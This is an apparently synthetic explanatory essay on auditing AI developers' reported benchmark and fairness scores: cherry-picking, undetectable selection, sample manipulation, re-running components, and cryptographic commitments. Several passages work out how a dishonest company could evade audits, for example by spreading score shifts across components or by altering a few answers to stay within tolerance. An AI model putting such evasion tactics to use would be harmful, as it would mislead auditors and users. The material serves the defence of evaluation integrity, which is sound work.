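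Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models. The higher-ranked model's lead was statistically significant in only three pairs, even assuming no hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. One of the three significant leads would no longer be significant if the developer had tested as few as three versions.

### Selection that leaves no trace

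Even if a reader can't judge one lead without knowing what the developer hid, a large collection of published results might show a pattern. Researchers have looked for such patterns in scientific articles by collecting t-statistics, which are estimated effects divided by their standard errors. Dividing a model's lead over a rival by the lead's standard error also gives a t-statistic.

Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, shows that some selection leaves no pattern to find. An honest t-statistic is the true effect H plus random noise Z, where Z has a standard normal distribution. Suppose that H also has a standard normal distribution, and that each researcher runs two tests with independent noise and reports the larger result. The published numbers then have the distribution of

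Z₁ + max(Z₂, Z₃),

where Z₁ is the true effect and the maximum comes from picking the luckier test. But an honest literature could produce exactly the same distribution. Z₁ would then be the noise, and the true effects would be distributed like max(Z₂, Z₃). No test that uses only the published numbers can tell these two cases apart, however many results it has.

Results chosen as the best of k tests also look like honestly reported results if the true effects include an independent, normally distributed component whose variance is at least (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k) times the noise variance, where ρ is the correlation between the tests. For the best of 27 independent tests, the component's variance must be at least 0.96 times the noise variance, which means its standard deviation must be at least 0.98 times that of the noise. For example, suppose benchmark scores have a standard error of 2.8 points.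 If the models' true scores included such a component with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points or more, the published scores would look like honestly reported scores even if every developer had picked the best of 27.

Other kinds of selection do leave traces. If researchers run a second test only when the first isn't significant, the distribution of published results jumps at the significance threshold. Similarly, an AI developer might retest a model only when it falls short of a rival's score or a pass mark. A tester could look for too many scores just above that threshold.

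Even when selection leaves a trace, it can be too faint to detect. Faridani proves that if true effects are spread over a range of values, and the share of selected results is of order 1/√n in a collection of n results, no valid test of the published t-statistics detects the selection more often than its false-positive rate. 1/√n is 5% for 400 results (20 selected results) and 1% for 10,000 (100 selected results). These figures only indicate the scale, because the theorem describes what happens as n grows and doesn't set an exact cut-off.

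A little selection is harder to detect than most small effects. In most problems, a test can detect a departure from the null hypothesis of a few multiples of 1/√n, but it can't detect selection that small because a slightly different set of true effects would produce almost the same published results.

Faridani proposes a test that, given enough data, can detect any form of selection that leaves a trace in the published results. It measures how far those results are from the closest distribution that honest reporting could produce. In a sample of 19,155 results from economics articles, the test found distortions in all four research designs covered. It found none in 17,680 results from large medical trials, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out selection that leaves no trace.

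### An inspector with an unbiased sample

An outsider who can collect new results doesn't face the same limit. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) compares a reader who has only the published results with an inspector who can draw a random sample of datasets and run the algorithm on them.

In one model of selective reporting, a new algorithm improves on an old one by a different amount on each dataset. The improvements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reporter publishes only the most favourable. If the true average improvement is zero and the reporter publishes the best ten of 30 datasets, the published improvements would average about 1.06. An average of 0.52 across ten datasets is enough for significance at the 5% level.

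Requiring the reporter to publish more results doesn't solve this, because a larger report makes a false claim look more convincing. The best ten of 20 datasets would have an average improvement of about 0.77, which is still significant. The best 100 of 200 would average about 0.80, and the threshold for significance would fall to 0.16.

Readers could protect themselves by dismissing any improvement that selection alone might produce. If the reporter may have published only the best tenth of its results, readers would have to dismiss average improvements below about 1.75, or below about 2.67 for the best hundredth. Komiyama and Maehara point out that readers rarely know how many results the reporter chose from, and that this approach would dismiss many real improvements.

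The inspector compares the published average with the average of a random sample. If both contain n results, the inspector flags the report when the published average is higher by more than

1.645 × √(2/n).

| Results in each sample | Smallest gap flagged |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.16 |

The inspector can detect smaller biases as the samples grow, without knowing how many results the reporter hid. But a longer report from the same selective reporter does not help the reader.

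Komiyama and Maehara tested selective reporting on 66 real datasets with two standard classification methods, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. The trees did better on average. By choosing the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression, a reporter could claim the opposite with a p-value of about 0.0026. An inspector who drew five datasets at random caught the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. Choosing five results from 66 is an extreme case, and a random sample of five would often miss a milder selection.

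The method also assumes that the inspector and the reporter agree on which datasets the claim covers. AI developers rarely define a list of these datasets. An inspector could draw from the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected, but these include only benchmarks that developers chose to highlight. It would be better for the inspector and the reporter to agree on the datasets before anyone tests the model.

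### Audit samples that the company supplies

Some audits depend on data that the company selects. For example, a bank might give an auditor a sample of its loan decisions so the auditor can check whether the bank's system treats men and women alike. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied how far a dishonest company could improve the result by manipulating the sample.

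The study's main measure is the disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower group's rate of favourable decisions by the higher group's. If a bank approves 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.6. Regulators often require at least 0.8. In the study, the auditor calculates the ratio from the sample, and a supervisory authority with access to all the data checks whether the sample is representative.

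The company looks for a version of the data that reaches the required ratio while changing as little else as possible. Some methods Lafargue and colleagues tested make certain real records more likely to enter the sample, and others alter the records. The company then draws samples from this version until one passes the authority's checks.

Lafargue and colleagues used seven datasets, six about people in the United States and one of artificially generated bank accounts. They trained a system on each and applied seven statistical tests of whether a sample matched the full data. For each method and sample size they drew 100 samples at a time, lowering the target ratio until at least one sample passed all seven tests. The table gives the highest ratio that any method achieved without detection:

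| What the system predicts | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income (a second census dataset) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

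The company could reach 0.8 on three of the seven datasets with either sample size. Two of these had true ratios close to 0.7, so the company didn't need to change much. On the other four, it could raise the ratio but not enough to comply. Doubling the sample lowered the highest ratio the company could reach without being detected in every case.

The fraud dataset shows why rare outcomes are easy to manipulate. Only about 1% of its accounts are fraudulent, so a sample of 2,000 would contain roughly 20 cases. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have 5 and 15 cases, a ratio of 0.33. Removing five cases from the second group and adding five to the first brings the ratio to 1 and leaves 99.5% of the sample unchanged.

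On three datasets, one type of test rejected every sample from the methods that altered people's characteristics or relabelled their group or outcome. Methods that reused complete real records were much harder to detect. Lafargue and colleagues therefore recommend combining several tests, but this can raise the number of false alarms. If seven independent tests each wrongly reject 5% of honest samples, about 30% of honest samples will fail at least one. The actual tests overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but the authority would still need to adjust its thresholds.

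The results in the table are close to a worst case because the company knows which tests the authority will use and can discard samples that fail them. But an authority with all the data could calculate the true ratio directly, without relying on the sample. The risk is greatest when nobody looks at the full data unless a sample seems suspicious. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to ask for a large sample and not to let the company choose it freely.

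### Checking answers against outside knowledge

An auditor who can question the system directly doesn't depend on the company's sample, but the company may recognise the questions and change its answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who knows roughly what honest answers would look like and accepts the company's answers only if they appear both fair and plausible.

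This check fails if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, because the company can then submit a set of answers that satisfies both conditions, if one exists. A public benchmark or dataset is therefore a poor standard for checking honesty, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend that auditors collect their own labelled cases and keep them secret.

A company that doesn't know these labels can still change as few answers as possible and hope to stay within the auditor's tolerance. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 labelled cases, half from each of two groups, and accepts up to 10% disagreement. If the company's real system disagrees with 6% of the labels, the company can change 40 answers and stay within the tolerance, even if every change conflicts with a label. Turning 40 rejections into approvals in a group of 500 would hide 8 percentage points of the gap in approval rates.

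A stricter tolerance would make it harder for a dishonest company to avoid detection, but it could also fail an honest company whose system makes ordinary errors. In the theory, the chance of detection is zero when the auditor's own labels already look fair, and it rises to certainty when no fair set of answers lies within the tolerance. This result assumes that honest systems always stay within the tolerance and that the auditor has no reason to think one plausible system more likely than another.

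The auditor can also compare the company's answers with what ordinary users receive. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found large differences between the data TikTok supplied through its official channel and what its public app displayed. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, shows that such a comparison can work even when the two sources don't match exactly.

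In their experiment, on a set of US census records, the second source didn't state people's gender, so the auditor guessed it from their names with 94.2% accuracy. Even an honest company would therefore seem inconsistent in 5.8% of cases, or about 7 out of 127. If the company had changed 10% of its answers, the expected rate would be

0.10 × 0.942 + 0.90 × 0.058 = 14.6%,

or about 19 out of 127. The auditor flags the company if the number of mismatches is too high for guessing errors alone to explain. In the experiment, this detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks out of a total of 750 queries.

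The auditor has to learn the accuracy of the guesses from someone other than the company. If the company persuaded the auditor that guessing gender from names is right only 85% of the time, the auditor would expect about 19 mismatches from an honest company, and the manipulated answers would pass.

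## Re-running a few components

An outsider who can run a model on a few components can check those reported scores directly. If a shift affects two out of ten, the smallest number possible, and a tester re-runs three at random, the chance of including at least one affected component is

1 − C(8,3)/C(10,3) = 1 − 56/120 ≈ 53%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Components re-run | Chance of including an affected one |
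| --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 8 | 98% |

The re-run then has to show a clear difference. The overall chance of catching the shift is roughly the chance of including an affected component times the power of the check on that component. If that power is 80%, three re-runs catch the shift about 43% of the time.

### How many questions a re-run needs

Suppose the true score is near 80% and the reported one is 3 points too high. If the developer and the tester each use their own questions, 80% power at a size of 5% takes

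(1.96 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03² ≈ 2,800

questions in each run. With 200 questions per component, the power is about 12%, and the overall chance of catching the shift falls to about 6%.

Three checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would also flag about 14% of honest reports. Limiting the combined false-positive rate to 5% lowers the power of each 2,800-question check from 80% to 66%, and the overall chance of detection to 35%.

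A developer can make detection harder by spreading the shift across more components. If it moves 1.5 points within each of two pairs of components, instead of 3 points within one pair, the tester's sample includes at least one affected component 83% of the time, but each check at the 5% significance level has only 29% power. The overall chance of detection, accounting for samples with several affected components, falls from 44% to 31%.

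Using the same questions in both runs saves a lot of work, because a hard question lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. The remaining noise comes from questions that the model gets right in one run and wrong in the other. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with official records item by item. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed.

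If two honest runs disagree on 8% of questions, the tester needs about 700 questions instead of 2,800. False grades would add some disagreements, so the tester would actually need closer to 850. Without the developer's item-level records, the tester would have to estimate the disagreement rate from repeated runs.

If the records include the model's answers, the tester can grade those answers again without running the model, which takes even less work. If 3% of the grades are false, a random sample of 99 items has a 95% chance of including at least one false grade.

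### What re-runs have found

Epoch AI compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, with its own runs. It used one model per developer, the best it had tested, from those released between 2023 and 2025:

| Model | Reported | Re-run | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
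| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But the test could easily have missed inflation of a few points. Grok 4's reported score could have exceeded the re-run by 3.9 points, and Opus 4.1's by 6.3, without the difference being significant. With a standard error of 2.7, the test would detect a 3-point inflation only about 20% of the time.

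Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. The other seven reported scores were on average 1.1 points higher than the re-runs. If the errors are independent, that average has a standard error of about 1.0 points, so it is compatible with no inflation or with inflation of about 3 points.

Choosing a different model could have changed the result. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings.

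In a larger comparison, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the research fellowship programme SPAR, matched 194 reported scores with independent ones. The reported scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.51 to 6.55. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, language models helped to match model and benchmark names, and judged whether the test methods matched when the records were unclear. The project's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. Differences in setup probably account for some of the 5-point gap.

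Lin and Lin matched 824 scores from Artificial Analysis with developers' own scores on 13 benchmarks, about four times as many pairs. They studied the effect on rankings but didn't report the gaps between the paired scores.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result for DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 maths competition. These matches are weaker evidence about the developers because CAISI was trying to rule out mistakes in its own setup, and a tester who expects a match may keep looking for mistakes until the scores agree.

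DeepSeek V4 Pro compared less well with US models on some benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including a private software test. Selection or contamination could explain the difference even if none of the reported scores were false.

All these comparisons use scores for whole benchmarks, so they can't show whether anyone moved points between subjects within a benchmark. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that third parties run every benchmark in a model release. Third parties now do this only for some safety evaluations.

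### Telling a different setup from a shift

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, changed scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some companies that host open-weight models also cut answers short.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case among eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark's software stopped a model at its first line break, before it had answered. Letting the model finish, and removing its reasoning before extracting the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

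The tester should start with the developer's stored answers, if they are available. Berriche and colleagues point out that regrading stored answers isolates the effect of the grading rule exactly, whereas new answers can differ for many reasons. If the stored answers, graded and sorted by the published rules, don't produce the reported component score, neither chance nor the way the developer ran the model can explain the gap, though a spreadsheet error could.

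If the stored answers produce the reported score but a new run doesn't, re-running the other components can help explain why. Z.ai supplied a special prompt for maths, and CAISI's maths scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would get lower maths scores than Z.ai, just as if the developer had moved points into maths. But moving points into maths would also make another component's reported score too low, so that component would score higher than reported when re-run. A missing maths prompt would lower the tester's maths scores and total without raising any other component's score.

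Testers often lack the details they need to reproduce a test setup. *Evaluation Cards* lists 213 results for GPT-5, and 202 of them are missing the temperature (a setting that controls how much answers vary) or the limit on answer length.

Even with full access, a failed re-run may be the tester's fault. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce results from machine-learning papers. With the papers' released code, data and model weights, the best agent reproduced only 14 of 34.

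### Choosing what to re-run

If the developer knows which components the tester will re-run, it can shift points among the others. The tester should therefore choose components at random after the developer has finalized the report. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) suggests selecting audit questions with a public value that nobody can predict, such as a lottery result. The same method could select components, and would let the developer confirm that the tester hadn't picked them to get a particular result.

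Choosing the component with the highest residual can improve the odds of re-running one that was shifted. With ten components and the prediction errors assumed earlier, a component that gained 3 points has the highest residual about 24% of the time, while a random pick would find it 10% of the time. For a 10-point gain, the highest residual identifies the component about 70% of the time. But part of the highest residual is usually luck. In an honest report it averages 7.5 points, and about 2.5 of those would disappear in a re-run with new questions.

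Disagreement between sources is another reason to re-run a component. *Evaluation Cards* lists scores from 84.7% to 98.9% for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. The higher score came from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, so a flattering report from the developer can't explain it either.

A sensible plan would be to re-run some components picked at random and some that look suspicious, and keep the two sets of results separate. Only the random set can show how often reported scores are wrong in general.

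Within a component, the tester can limit expensive checks to items that could change the conclusion. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, November 2026) gives an exact rule for when to stop checking. It compares procedures for answering the same questions when each correct answer costs money to find. For every unchecked item, the rule assumes the outcome most favourable to a rival procedure. If no rival could then beat the chosen procedure by more than the allowed margin, the tester can stop.

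In one study, two procedures gave different answers on only five of 48 reports about electricity forecasts. Checking those five proved that the procedures were equally accurate, and checking all 48 showed that each was right only eight times. A tester could likewise find out which of two graders was more accurate by checking only the answers they graded differently, but this would miss mistakes that both graders made, for example because of a faulty answer key.

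### Publishing item-level results

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every published benchmark score should come with the questions, answers, grades and test conditions behind it, where law and ethics allow. If the release also included category labels, anyone could recompute the component scores and check whether someone had moved a question from one subject to another.

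These records don't prove that the named model produced the answers, or that the developer published a typical run. A developer could invent correct answers along with the grades, and only running the model would expose that. Published test questions are also more likely to end up in training data.

Some item-level archives exist. The paper presents one called OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models, but says that such data are still rarely shared. The archive that Batzner and colleagues describe covers 22,235 models, but item-level files are optional and 98% of its rows don't identify the service that ran the model. When they re-ran one benchmark, their questions differed from those in the official records even though both had followed the same recipe, so the scores weren't comparable.

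### Committing to results in advance

A developer can commit to a file of results by publishing its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Once the tester has chosen which components to check, the developer hands over the file and the tester recalculates the hash. A match shows that the results haven't changed since the developer published the hash, but they could have been false from the start.

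*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement to trace changes after it was published. The model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A rival model's score on a difficult maths benchmark went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. A commitment would have provided a reliable record of the original figures, but it couldn't have shown which figures were right.

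Committing to the benchmarks, categories and settings before running anything is more useful, because the developer then can't choose them after seeing the results. Testers can do this too, as CAISI did with its set of benchmarks when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Proving which model produced a score

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing private data such as the model's weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that weights the developer has committed to give the claimed result on stated data.

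*Confidential Guardian* (2025) sets out similar steps for checking a model's confidence scores. The developer commits to a model and a dataset, proves each prediction, sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, and calculates the accuracy of each group. The same steps could prove every component score if the predictions were grouped by subject instead. A developer that had committed to the subject labels couldn't shift points between subjects without failing the check.

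The developer could still choose favourable questions, train on them, or give customers a different model. Some tools also prove less. One described in *Theory Under Construction* (2026) proves that a score follows from a set of hidden answers on a claimed dataset, but not where the answers came from.

Such proofs still take too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of parameters (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). Researchers have also proposed running audits inside trusted hardware, which can certify which program it ran, but this guarantee depends on the hardware being secure.

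Couteau and colleagues propose a method that takes less work, in which the developer evaluates a large random set of items and the auditor checks a small part of it. To detect a gap of g, the developer's work grows in proportion to 1/g² and the auditor's in proportion to 1/g. For a 3-point gap (g = 0.03), 1/g² is about 1,100 and 1/g is about 33, before multiplying by constants that depend on the error rates allowed.

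The saving depends on whether the auditor can reproduce the developer's grades. If honest evaluations disagree by κ on average, the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. The 8% disagreement seen on WikiFact would eliminate any gap below 16 points. The method would therefore suit stored answers with clear grading rules better than fresh runs of a model whose answers vary. Couteau and colleagues present it as a theoretical framework, not a finished auditing system.
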